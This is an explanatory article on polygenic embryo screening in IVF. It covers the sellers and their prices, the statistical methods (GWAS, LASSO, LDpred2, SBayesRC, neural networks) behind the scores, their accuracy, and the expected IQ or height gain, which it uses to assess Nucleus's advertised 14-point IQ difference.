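# Machine-learned polygenic scores in embryo selection: what happens when an imperfect proxy is optimized

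## What is polygenic embryo screening, and who sells it?

Polygenic embryo screening is a genetic test for embryos conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF). A company reads each embryo's DNA and computes scores that estimate the future child's risk of common diseases such as type 2 diabetes, breast cancer or schizophrenia. Some companies also predict height, body mass index (BMI) or IQ. The parents use the scores to help decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. American companies have sold the test since 2019.

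The scores come from statistical models that researchers fit to the genomes and health records of hundreds of thousands of adults, most of them of European ancestry. The companies then apply these models to embryos, which are siblings and will not reach the usual age of heart disease or dementia until the 2070s or later. Parents want a child who fares well in life, and they use the score as a proxy for that. Much of the scientific argument over the practice concerns how good a proxy the score remains once parents use it to choose an embryo.

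### One couple, from egg retrieval to transfer

Suppose a couple in their early thirties want one child and decide to use the test. *The practical guide to superbabies* (GeneSmith, 2026) describes the steps a customer takes. Its pseudonymous author works for Herasight, which sells the test, and owns stock in Genomic Prediction, which also sells it.

The clinic first uses a blood test and an ultrasound scan to estimate how many eggs it might collect from the woman. She then injects hormones for 10 to 12 days so that many eggs mature instead of the usual one. A doctor collects the eggs under ultrasound guidance about 36 hours after a final "trigger" shot. Most women have bloating and some discomfort, and about 1 percent are hospitalized. GeneSmith expects most couples with a woman aged 25 to 35 to need two to four rounds, at $14,000 to $40,000 each, to get enough embryos to choose from.

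The laboratory fertilizes the eggs and lets the embryos grow for at least five days. By then each has about 100 cells. An embryologist removes three to six cells from the trophectoderm, the outer layer that will form the placenta, leaving the inner cells that will form the baby. According to Orchid, another of the sellers, clinics usually put the chance that an embryo stops growing after the biopsy at 1 to 5 percent. The clinic freezes the embryos and sends the cells to the testing laboratory by courier.

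A few cells hold too little DNA to read directly. Good sequencing reads each stretch 30 times or more and destroys the DNA in the process, so the laboratory first makes many copies, which introduces errors and gaps. Companies then use different methods to read the DNA. The oldest uses a SNP array, a chip that checks about 1.7 million positions where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, and software infers much of the rest. Orchid's *Patient Information* reports that the company's whole-genome sequencing covers more than 99 percent of the genome. Herasight can also work from the sparse data of an ordinary chromosome test by sequencing both parents in detail and inferring which stretches of their chromosomes each embryo received. This allows couples whose embryos are already frozen to use the test without a second biopsy.

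Orchid returns results in three to four weeks and includes a session with a genetic counselor. Chromosome results usually matter most in the decision. If a couple has eight embryos and three have a missing or extra chromosome, five remain. Orchid estimates that about 3 percent of the embryos it screens have a significant single-gene finding, which will probably affect the choice too. The couple then uses the polygenic scores mainly to rank the remaining embryos.

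The report gives several figures for each embryo, and an embryo can look good on some and bad on others. GeneSmith shows one with a slightly raised IQ prediction, a slightly raised risk of ADHD and a 9 percent lifetime risk of schizophrenia, and thinks almost all parents would pass it over. Most of the parents GeneSmith has spoken with rule out embryos at very high risk of something serious, then choose the best of the rest on one or two measures, usually IQ or a disease that runs in the family. A few build spreadsheets with a weight for every condition. Some companies also supply a single total score. Metacelsus (2026), a blogger who is planning children this way, explains in *Embryo selection and economic discounting* that the company weights the predicted risk of each disease by the years of healthy life lost to it, then adds up the results.

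The clinic then thaws the chosen embryo and transfers it, but it may not implant. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body of US fertility doctors, warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that patients may have to fall back on embryos with higher predicted risks. It adds that many IVF cycles yield too few embryos for a ranking to matter much.

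### How it differs from older embryo tests

Doctors have used preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) on embryos since the early 1990s. PGT-M looks for a known fault in a single gene, such as the one that causes cystic fibrosis, when the parents risk passing it on. PGT-A looks for missing or extra chromosomes, such as the extra chromosome 21 that causes Down syndrome. PGT-SR looks for large chromosomal rearrangements when a parent carries one. Companies often call polygenic screening PGT-P by analogy. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024) avoid that name in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* to distinguish the practice from the more diagnostic tests.

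Their review contrasts the variants that PGT-M looks for with those in a polygenic score. A PGT-M variant is rare, usually alters a protein, and gives a person who inherits it a moderate to near-certain chance of illness, by a mechanism that biologists at least partly understand. The variants in a polygenic score are common and mostly lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. They usually have no effect themselves but lie near an unknown variant that does. Each is associated with a small change in risk, and most people with even a high total score stay well. If a disease affects 10 percent of the population, a person at triple the average risk still has a 70 percent chance of never getting it. Most people who do get the disease have scores that would have put them in the low-risk group.

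Some cases of polygenic embryo screening are closer to single-gene testing than to ordinary polygenic scoring. For example, GeneSmith describes a Herasight customer with type 1 diabetes whose husband carries a variant that cuts the risk of the disease by about 97 percent, so four of the couple's embryos are almost certain not to develop it.

### What a polygenic score is

A variant is a spot in the genome where people differ, most often by one letter of DNA. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version, at most one from each parent. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of variants, one at a time, for association with a trait across many people, and estimates how much each copy adds. To calculate a person's polygenic score, researchers multiply the number of copies the person carries at each variant by the estimated effect per copy, then add up the results.

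Each copy of a height-increasing variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimeter, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). The example here uses three invented variants in that range and three embryos whose parents both carry one copy of each.

| Variant | Effect per copy | Copies in embryo A | Copies in embryo B | Copies in embryo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 mm | 2 | 1 | 0 |
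| Second | 0.5 mm | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0.3 mm | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Score | | 2.1 mm | 1.9 mm | 1.3 mm |

Embryo A ranks first, 0.8 millimeters ahead of embryo C. Real scores add up hundreds or thousands of variants in the same way, and the differences can be large enough that a parent might care about them. For a disease, the sum measures risk instead of millimeters, and the company converts it into a percentage.

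A score's accuracy is usually measured by variance explained (R²), the share of the differences between people in a trait that the score accounts for. It ranges from zero, where the score has no predictive value, to 100 percent, where it predicts the trait exactly. Porneso gives 10 percent as the average across traits, and ASRM's committee gives 5 to 10 percent. A score with an R² of 10 percent is a weak predictor for any one person, because people with identical scores would still vary about 95 percent as much as the whole population does (the square root of 0.9, in standard deviations). Martschenko and Trejo point out in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that accuracy differs a good deal from trait to trait. The score for a particular trait may therefore be more or less accurate than the average.

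In optimization terms, the score is a proxy, the measured quantity people choose by, and the child's later health or ability is the target, the outcome they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what it stands for once people select on it. This could happen in embryo selection. Parents who choose the top-scoring embryo cannot tell whether it scored well because it carries variants that protect health, because the GWAS overestimated some effects, or because it carries variants that happened to be common among healthy people for social reasons.

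### The companies in late 2026

Genomic Prediction opened the market in 2019 and announced the first baby from a polygenically selected embryo in 2021. It sells its tests as LifeView, and its Embryo Health Score covers cardiovascular disease, diabetes, certain cancers and mental health conditions (Femtech Insider, 2025). Orchid followed in 2023 with whole-genome sequencing. Both companies screened only for disease and refused to score traits such as height or IQ, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 blog post whose author declares conflicts of interest.

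That restraint ended in mid-2025. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that had sold genetic tests to adults, announced a partnership that let Genomic Prediction's customers send Nucleus their raw embryo data and receive predictions of height, BMI, IQ, eye color and handedness. Within weeks Herasight announced an IQ score, and its *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* presented scores for 17 diseases. In October 2025 Nucleus released disease models under the name Origin. Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025) lists nine: type 1 and type 2 diabetes, breast and prostate cancer, coronary heart disease, high blood pressure, Alzheimer's disease, arthritis and endometriosis. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told Axios that the models use 7 million genetic markers and data from 1.5 million people.

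Companies still differ on which traits they screen for, if any. Orchid calculates only health risks, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, an NPR story from May 2026, while Herasight also predicts height, BMI, longevity and IQ. Nucleus offers the broadest range of traits, including hair color, baldness, acne and left-handedness. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus's test covers about 2,000 hereditary diseases plus traits. Nearly all of those diseases are presumably single-gene disorders.

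| Company | How it reads the embryo | Traits besides disease | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | SNP array | None | $3,250 for five embryos in mid-2025 (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Orchid | Whole-genome sequencing | None | About $10,000 per embryo for the top tier, Platinum, from one customer's report (GeneSmith) |
| Nucleus | Probably SNP array | Height, BMI, IQ, eye and hair color, others | From $30,000 for the IVF+ concierge package (Axios) |
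| Herasight | Whole-genome sequencing, or inference from chromosome-test data | Height, BMI, IQ, longevity | $50,000 for everything; health-only from $20,000 for ten embryos (GeneSmith) |

These prices are not directly comparable because the packages cover different things. Herasight's health-only product leaves out IQ, height and ADHD, so a customer who wants the IQ score has to buy the $50,000 version. GeneSmith estimates that most people will pay $55,000 to $150,000 in total, including IVF. Orchid tells customers to expect no insurance coverage. Smaller firms include Reticular, a newcomer that hopes to apply interpretable AI models of biology to embryo selection.

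Some customers want to avoid a particular disease. Michigan Public's story features a Las Vegas accountant with type 1 diabetes who signed up with Nucleus so that a child wouldn't have the same condition, and a Canadian customer of Herasight who mainly fears Alzheimer's but would also like the smartest children possible. The companies openly appeal to customers who want smarter children. In November 2026 Nucleus was projecting a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Buyers need a different figure, the gain over picking an embryo at random.

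Good figures on how many people use polygenic embryo screening are scarce, and most come from the companies that sell it. In 2024, Capalbo and colleagues put the number of couples at Genomic Prediction in the low hundreds, with a few reported births. By May 2026, the companies were telling NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and had helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. Nucleus claims a waitlist of more than 3,000 patients in its press release *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network*, but that figure doesn't show how many have been tested. *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* (Bonhomme, 2026) reports more than 100,000 American IVF births in 2024, so even several hundred screened babies would be less than 1 percent of one year's total.

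Most of the medical profession does not support this market. ASRM's committee says that clinics should not currently offer polygenic screening as a clinical service, and that selecting for traits such as height and intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. Companies can legally sell both in the United States.

### The steps between score and target

A high score leads to a child who fares well only if several things hold, and each of them can fail.

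- The label has to match the illness or ability that parents care about. A model learns to predict whatever the study recorded, and Capalbo and colleagues note that many diseases are varied and hard to diagnose, so the records contain errors.
- The training population has to resemble the family. The databases hold mostly adults of Western European origin, and the scores predict less well for people of other ancestries.
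- Within a family, part of the score may carry no information. Some variants predict a trait only because they go along with the home that parents provide or the group they belong to. Embryos of the same couple share both, so such variants cannot show which embryo will do better.
- Parents select on a single trait, or a short list, but they get a whole child. One variant can affect several traits (pleiotropy), and the side effects may be welcome or not. Metacelsus found that the couple's embryos with a high schizophrenia risk tended to have a high bipolar risk as well, so that avoiding one would help with the other.
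- The future environment has to be enough like the past one. A boy born in 2027 with a high genetic risk of heart disease will probably have no trouble until middle age, Metacelsus observes, and by 2072 treatment will likely look very different. Porneso offers a more extreme case: a score for educational achievement, fitted to women of the sixteenth century, would predict nothing about education today.

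## How does a model turn a genome into a score?

Once the weights are known, scoring an embryo takes only multiplication and addition, but finding the weights is harder. Researchers usually test each variant separately for association with the trait, then correct the results for the correlation between neighboring variants. Much of the data comes from UK Biobank, which holds the genomes and health records of about 500,000 people in Britain.

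### Testing one variant at a time

To test one variant's effect on height, a researcher groups people by whether they carry zero, one or two copies and fits a straight line through their heights. The slope is the estimated effect per copy. For a disease, the researcher instead fits a curve to the probability of having it. A GWAS repeats this for millions of variants.

A variant can pass such a test without affecting the trait. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2021) gives two main reasons, the first of which is population structure. Ancestry influences which variants people carry and where and how they grow up, so a variant can be correlated with a trait merely because both are common in the same group. To correct for this, researchers usually add 5 to 40 summary measures of ancestry, called principal components, to each regression. Some structure can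 remain, and this once led researchers to conclude wrongly that natural selection had acted on height variants in Europe.

The second reason is linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of nearby variants to be inherited together. Parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so close neighbors stay together for many generations. A variant that does nothing will show an association if its neighbor has an effect.

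A GWAS amounts to about a million independent tests, so geneticists count a variant as a finding only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. A good score also uses many variants that miss this threshold, because thousands of weak signals add up. Nucleus's ADHD score for adults used only the 12 variants that had passed the threshold in a 2019 study. In 2025, its competitor Herasight rebuilt the score, tested it in UK Biobank and found that it predicted no better than chance.

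### Two linked variants, one of them causal

Suppose variants A and B lie close together and are equally common. Each copy of A adds 1 millimeter of height, and B does nothing. Across people, the number of copies of A has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of copies of B.

Single-variant tests would give an effect of 1.0 millimeter for A and 0.8 for B, because people with an extra copy of B have on average 0.8 extra copies of A. A score that added these effects would be 1.8 millimeters higher for a person with one more copy of each, instead of 1. According to *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues, 2025), such sums across the genome would imply that variants explain more of a trait than is possible. The double counting is also uneven, because a causal variant with fifty close neighbors would count many times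 over, while an equally important one with no neighbors would count once.

A joint fit estimates both weights together, so that each variant gets credit only for what the other cannot explain. Privé, Arbel and Vilhjálmsson (2020), in *LDpred2*, give the general formula, which multiplies the single-variant results by the inverse of the matrix of correlations between variants. For two equally common variants with single-variant results a and b and correlation r, it comes to:

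weight on A = (a − r·b) / (1 − r²)

weight on B = (b − r·a) / (1 − r²)

With a = 1, b = 0.8 and r = 0.8, A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 0, which is correct. But real estimates contain some error. If the estimates were 0.95 for a and 0.85 for b, the joint fit would give A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. The errors have grown from 0.05 to 0.25, but the score still works well. The last column of the table shows how much of the real variation in height due to A each score accounts for.

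| How the weights are set | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the single-variant results | 1.00 | 0.80 | 92%, with differences 1.7 times too large |
| Joint fit, exact estimates | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Joint fit, small errors | 0.75 | 0.25 | 98% |
| Only B measured | – | 0.80 | 64% |

If the correlation were 0.99, both variants would show almost the same effect in the tests, and a tiny error could move all the weight to B. The score would still capture 98 percent of the variation, so a model can predict accurately without having found the causal variants. In *From Genotype to Phenotype*, Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021) describe the variants in current scores as "merely *tags*" for the causal ones. They consider correlation sufficient for prediction, whereas editing an embryo's genes would require knowing the causal variants. Two of the four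 authors own shares in Genomic Prediction.

A tag that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular couple choosing an embryo. Suppose the laboratory measures only B, and A and B each occur on half of all chromosomes. A parent with one copy of B passes it to about half the embryos, which then score higher. In 81 percent of such parents, the chromosome with B also carries A and the other carries neither, so the ranking is correct. In 18 percent, the parent's two chromosomes are the same at A, so the score ranks the embryos by a difference that does not exist. In the remaining 1 percent, the ranking is backwards. Averaged over many couples, an embryo with B gains 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80 millimeters, which is exactly the weight the score gives B. Tagging alone therefore does not weaken a score among siblings on average, though it does weaken scores in other ancestries, where the correlations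 between variants differ.

### Fitting a million weights together

With a million variants, researchers need a way to stop the joint fit from chasing noise. Raben and colleagues use LASSO, a standard method of penalized regression. It picks the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼwⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

- n is the number of people in the training data.
- yᵢ is the trait of person i, such as height, measured from the average.
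- xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i carries, also measured from the average.
- wⱼ is the weight on variant j. The sum of xᵢⱼwⱼ over all variants is the person's polygenic score.
- The first term is half the average squared gap between people's actual traits and their scores.
- The second term is the penalty. It adds up the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs, and multiplies the total by λ, a number that the researcher chooses.

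UK Biobank has more variants than people. Without the penalty, countless sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, and most would predict poorly for new people. The penalty adds λ to the total being minimized for every unit of weight, including the first, so a variant gets a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty adds, and all others get exactly zero. Raben and colleagues' height score keeps about 22,000 variants. In the toy example with small errors, a strong enough penalty removes B, but it also shrinks the weight on A to 0.50, half its true effect.

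To choose λ, Richland and colleagues fit the model with many values of λ on 70 percent of the people and keep the value that predicts best in another 10 percent. They test the final model on the remaining 20 percent. A joint fit can also reverse the sign of a variant's effect. If the tests of A and B had produced 0.95 and 0.70, the joint fit would have given B a weight of −0.17, as though it made people shorter. Their version of LASSO doesn't let a variant's sign change this way. It uses far fewer variants than the ordinary version and predicts about as well.

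### Shrinking the estimates with prior expectations

LASSO in this form needs every participant's genome and records, which privacy rules often keep researchers from sharing. Researchers can usually share GWAS results, and LDpred2 works from those plus a table of correlations between variants, which can be calculated from a different group of people.

The method starts from an assumption about effects in general, called a prior. A share p of the variants has an effect, and those effects follow a bell curve centered on zero. All other effects are exactly zero. LDpred2 then goes through the variants one by one. It subtracts from each single-variant result whatever the current weights of the neighbors already explain, and calls the remainder b̃. It calculates the probability P that the variant has an effect at all, given b̃. Its best guess for the weight is then:

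weight = P × b̃ / (1 + Mp / (n·h²))

Here M is the number of variants, n is the number of people in the GWAS, and h² is the share of the differences in the trait that all the variants together could explain. Each variant's weight depends on the weights of nearby variants, so the program makes many passes through the genome and averages the results.

The formula shrinks estimates more when the data are weak. Suppose there are a million variants, 1 percent of them have effects, and h² is 0.4. With 300,000 people, the denominator is 1.08, so a variant that almost certainly has an effect loses 8 percent of its estimated size. With 30,000 people, it loses 45 percent. Variants with weak evidence of an effect shrink further because P is small.

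Privé and colleagues compared methods on eight diseases by AUC, the probability that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. Random scores would give 50 percent. LDpred2 averaged 65.1 percent, a version of LASSO for GWAS results 63.8 percent, and two other Bayesian methods 62.9 and 61.5 percent. The four averages are within 4 percentage points of one another, and the highest is about 35 points below perfect prediction.

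LDpred2 treats every variant alike before it is fitted to the data. But biologists have useful information about many variants, such as whether they change a protein or lie in DNA that has barely changed across mammals. *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SBayesRC, which uses 96 annotations of this kind. Its prior has five groups of variants, one with no effect and four with typical effects from very small to fairly large. The annotations change the probability that a variant belongs to each group, and the model learns from the data how much each annotation should count. If variant A changes a protein and variant B lies in DNA with no known function, SBayesRC can give A more weight even when the two are almost perfectly correlated.

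In tests on 28 traits, Zheng and colleagues compared SBayesRC with its predecessor, which used about 1 million variants and no annotations. Using 7 million variants without annotations improved accuracy by 2.8 percent, and adding annotations to the smaller set improved it by 3.2 percent. Doing both improved it by 14 percent, which would raise an R² of 10 percent to 11.4 percent. Their explanation is that annotations can mislead when the causal variant is missing from the data. If the data include B but not the causal variant A, the model attributes A's effect to B, which skews its estimates for variants with B's annotations.

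Herasight's disease scores use annotations on about 7.3 million variants. Academic groups use the same approach. For example, *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* applied SBayesRC to 8.1 million variants.

### Borrowing data from related traits

Adding people to the training data usually improves a score's accuracy more than using a better algorithm does. Raben and colleagues found that accuracy grows roughly as N/(N + b), where N is the number of people in the training data and b is a constant that depends on the trait. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then levels off at a ceiling set by how heritable the trait is.

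When no more patients are available, researchers can use data on traits with similar genetic causes. The usual tool, MTAG, estimates the genetic correlations between the traits, then combines each variant's results across them, giving more weight to large studies and closely related traits. *Genome-wide association study reveals mechanisms underlying dilated cardiomyopathy and myocardial resilience* used it on a disease in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens. Adding two heart measurements from MRI scans of about 36,000 people was worth as much as 73 percent more data on the disease. Under the formula above, that would raise accuracy by about 27 percent if N had equaled b beforehand.

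When MTAG pools traits, it assumes that all variants share the same pattern of effects across them, as *Pinpointing novel risk loci for Lewy body dementia* explains. Some variants do not fit this pattern, so one that affects an MRI measurement but not the disease can still get a weight in the disease score. MTAG's developers recommend using only traits with a genetic correlation above 0.7, but even then the score partly predicts something other than the disease. A company's choice of training traits therefore affects what its score predicts.

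### What deep learning has added

All the scores so far are weighted sums, in which each copy of a variant adds the same amount regardless of the person's other variants. Neural networks could in principle do better by finding variants whose effects depend on each other, but they have rarely done so yet.

In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on 28 traits with data from 125,000 people in UK Biobank. Using genetic data alone, the typical network was only 93 percent as accurate as a published linear score for the same trait. However, networks that could model interactions between variants did about 7 percent better than networks that could only add up the variants' effects.

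Even that advantage may overstate how much combinations of variants matter. Suppose a causal variant is missing from the data and two nearby variants are each imperfectly correlated with it. Together, the two may predict whether a person carries it better than either does alone. A network that uses this will seem to have found an interaction between two genes, although the missing variant's effect is simply additive. In one simulation where every variant had a purely additive effect, the more flexible networks still did 3.7 percent better than the additive ones. When a trait was simulated entirely from four-way interactions, the advantage was only about 10 percent, because a simple sum captures much of the effect of interactions.

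Other results are somewhat better for deep learning. *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction* (2025) compared a network with a linear model on five disorders. The two performed about equally well on people from the original study. In a separate sample, the network's AUC was 0.026 higher on average for ADHD, autism and depression. *Genetic risk predictions using deep learning models with summary data* (2026) showed that networks can learn from GWAS results about as well as from individual genomes, so they can be trained on much larger studies. The networks' accuracy depended heavily on design choices such as the number of layers.

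Deep learning may be more useful for setting the prior. *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations* (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the likely size of a variant's effect from its annotations. Larger networks explained three UK Biobank traits better than smaller ones, provided the training accounted for correlations between variants. The score is still a sum, with weights improved by the network.

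### What the training objective leaves out

All of these methods fit weights to predict well among unrelated adults, but parents need weights that rank siblings correctly. The only data about people in the LASSO formula are their traits and variants, and no term depends on whether a variant causes anything or on which of two siblings is taller. In the Bayesian methods, a "causal" variant is only one that keeps its association with the trait after the model accounts for neighboring variants.

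A variant C might have no biological effect but be more common in families that send their children to good schools. C would then help to predict education among unrelated adults, so a model reduces its error by giving C a positive weight. But C wouldn't predict any differences between one couple's embryos, because they would all grow up in the same home. It would mislead the parents whenever it affected the ranking, unlike the tag B, which is right on average among siblings.

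Parents' genes can produce the same pattern. A variant that leads parents to read more to their children may be associated with the children's education even when the children did not inherit it. Brandes and colleagues call this an indirect genetic effect, and an ordinary GWAS mixes it with the direct effect of the child's own variants.

A larger GWAS will not correct this, because it estimates the association between C and education more precisely but doesn't shrink it. Standard tests will not reveal the problem either, because the people held back for testing are usually unrelated adults from the same biobank. According to King's College London's *what do polygenic scores really predict*, most studies of polygenic scores compare unrelated people and may implicitly assume that the results also hold within families.

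Researchers could train on families instead, since chance decides which variants each child inherits, but too few families have taken part. Brandes and colleagues note that families are harder to recruit, and that two parents and a child count as only one data point even though researchers have to read three genomes. Researchers usually compromise by training on unrelated people and then checking the score on siblings. The score keeps more of its accuracy among siblings for some traits than for others.

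### How accurate are current scores?

For diseases, researchers usually report variance explained on the liability scale. They assume that everyone has a continuous underlying risk, called liability, and that people above a threshold get the disease. Liability R² is the share of the variance in liability that the score explains.

In *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, Moore and colleagues (2025) reported for Herasight that its type 2 diabetes score explains 21 percent of the variance, the most of any of the company's 17 disease scores. The training data included about 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without it. The table compares this result with those for other traits. Raben and colleagues report correlations, so the table shows their squares, which give variance explained.

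| Trait | Variance explained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lipoprotein(a), a blood fat | 57% | Raben and colleagues, 2021 |
| Height | 41% | Raben and colleagues, 2021 |
| | 40% | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| BMI | 12% | Raben and colleagues, 2021 |
| | 16% | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| Cognitive test scores | 9–16% | Raben and colleagues, 2021 |
| Educational attainment | 7% | Raben and colleagues, 2021 |
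| Type 2 diabetes (liability) | 21% | Moore and colleagues, 2025 |
| Prostate cancer, high blood pressure, Alzheimer's (liability) | Over 15% each | Herasight, 2025 |
| ADHD | About 1% | Herasight, 2025, on the best available scores |

These figures are for people of mostly European ancestry. Zheng and colleagues used Dutch volunteers for their independent test, while the training data came from elsewhere. The Alzheimer's score predicts well partly because a single variant, APOE ε4, has an unusually strong effect.

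A score with an R² of 21 percent separates people at the extremes fairly well. Suppose 31 percent of people eventually get type 2 diabetes, the figure Genomic Prediction uses. Under the liability model, someone with an average score would have a 29 percent risk. Someone in the top 2 percent of scores would have a risk of at least 68 percent, and someone in the bottom 2 percent would have a risk of at most 6 percent. Most people have scores near the middle, where the differences in risk are much smaller.

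Companies' accuracy figures are often not comparable. Herasight calculated that its scores explained on average 2.2 times as much liability as Orchid's and 2.9 times as much as Genomic Prediction's, but it has an obvious interest in the result. It also pointed out that Orchid had included age when measuring its diabetes model's accuracy. Older people are more likely to have diabetes, so including age improves a model's predictions without making its genetic score more accurate, and it cannot help parents choose between embryos that are all the same age. Taken at face value, Orchid's headline figure implied a liability R² of about 17 percent, while a measure of the genetic score alone, which Orchid gave in a footnote, implied about 5 percent.

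## How much does choosing the best-scoring embryo achieve?

For a trait such as height or IQ, the benefit depends on how many embryos a couple has, how accurate the score is and how much people differ in the trait. Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos*, measure it by the expected gain. This is the average difference between the child from the best-scoring embryo and the child from a randomly chosen embryo of the same couple. The usual formula is:

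expected gain = i_n × √(R²/2) × SD

- n is the number of embryos, and i_n is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.
- R² is the variance explained. The right figure here is the one among siblings, which may be lower than the published one.
- SD is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ.

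With five embryos and a score that explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, the expected gain is 1.16 × √0.05 × 15 = 3.9 points.

The analysis behind the formula comes from Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. They estimated that the scores of the time would add about 2.5 centimeters of height or 2.5 IQ points on average. With five embryos, a gain of 2.5 IQ points corresponds to an R² of about 4 percent. In an earlier, similar calculation, the writer Gwern Branwen's online essay *Embryo selection* put the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 3 IQ points with the best score of 2016, and at 9 points with a score that captured everything common variants can explain.

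### Why embryos of one couple differ less than strangers

The formula divides R² by two because embryos of the same couple have half as much variance in their scores as unrelated people do. A single variant shows why. If it occurs on half of all chromosomes, a quarter of people carry no copies, half carry one and a quarter carry two, so the variance in the number of copies across the population is 0.5.

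A parent with one copy of the variant has a 50% chance of passing it to each embryo, which adds 0.25 to the variance in the number of copies among that parent's embryos. A parent with no copies or two copies adds nothing, because every embryo inherits the same allele from them. Half of parents have exactly one copy, so the average parent adds 0.125 and the average couple adds 0.25, which is half the variance in the population.

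The same holds for a whole score. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) models each embryo's score as the average of the parents' scores plus a random part that differs from embryo to embryo. Each term has a variance of R²/2. Parents can select on the random part, but all their embryos share the average. The embryos of a couple with very high scores therefore vary about as much in score as those of a couple with very low scores.

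To check this, Lencz and colleagues paired real genomes at random into 5,000 virtual couples for each of two diseases and simulated 20 embryos per couple. The variance among siblings was 4 percent below the predicted half for a schizophrenia score and 14 percent below it for a Crohn's disease score. Real couples may depart from the rule a little more because, as Turley and colleagues note, people tend to marry people like themselves. When partners have similar scores, a larger share of the variance lies between families.

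### More embryos or a better score

The table shows the expected gain in IQ points for two levels of accuracy.

| Embryos | i_n | Gain if R² is 10% | Gain if R² is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

A second embryo adds 1.9 points at the lower accuracy, while the eleventh through twentieth together add 1.1. An eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than the first ten, and when it does, the margin is usually small because very high scores are rare. Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten raises the gain by 32 percent, and doubling it again raises the gain by 21 percent. Doubling R² always raises it by 41 percent. These figures are consistent with Karavani and colleagues' finding that the gain rises very slowly with the number of embryos and faster with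 accuracy.

Better scores have increased the gain since 2019. The height scores described earlier explain about 40 percent of the variance among unrelated people. If they did as well among siblings, choosing among five embryos would add about 3.6 centimeters, assuming a standard deviation of 7 centimeters within each sex.

These are averages, and individual children will vary widely around them. Suppose a score explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, a couple has ten embryos, and siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5. The child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than the child from a randomly chosen one of the others about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the embryo were chosen blindly. In the large families that Karavani and colleagues studied, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest. For education, Turley and colleagues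 put the expected gain from ten embryos at about half a year of schooling for parents of European ancestry, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 3.2 years less to 4.2 years more.

### The advertised 14 points

A bell curve is symmetric, so the worst of ten embryos is on average as far below the mean as the best is above it. The expected gap between best and worst is therefore twice the expected gain.

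The 14.3 IQ points that Nucleus advertises for ten embryos are the predicted difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. According to Radar Digital, the company's own technical document gives the advantage over an average embryo as about 7.2 points. For five embryos, the difference between highest and lowest is 10.8 points and the gain over average is 5.4. A couple who chose among ten embryos without using the scores would have a 1 in 10 chance of picking the lowest-scoring one, so few customers would avoid a 14-point loss by paying for the test.

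The formula reproduces Nucleus's figure if R² is 19 percent: 1.54 × √0.095 × 15 = 7.1 points. Nucleus, which sells the score, reports that its model explained about 19 percent of the variation in a test on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank. That is more than the 9 to 16 percent that Raben and colleagues gave for cognitive test scores in 2021. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) cites an outside analysis that put the gain closer to 5 points, which would correspond to an R² of about 9 percent. Geneticist Sasha Gusev's blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an upper bound of about 6 points for ten embryos. Gusev's bound and Nucleus's estimate cannot both be right, because Gusev and Nucleus disagree about how much a score can explain within families.

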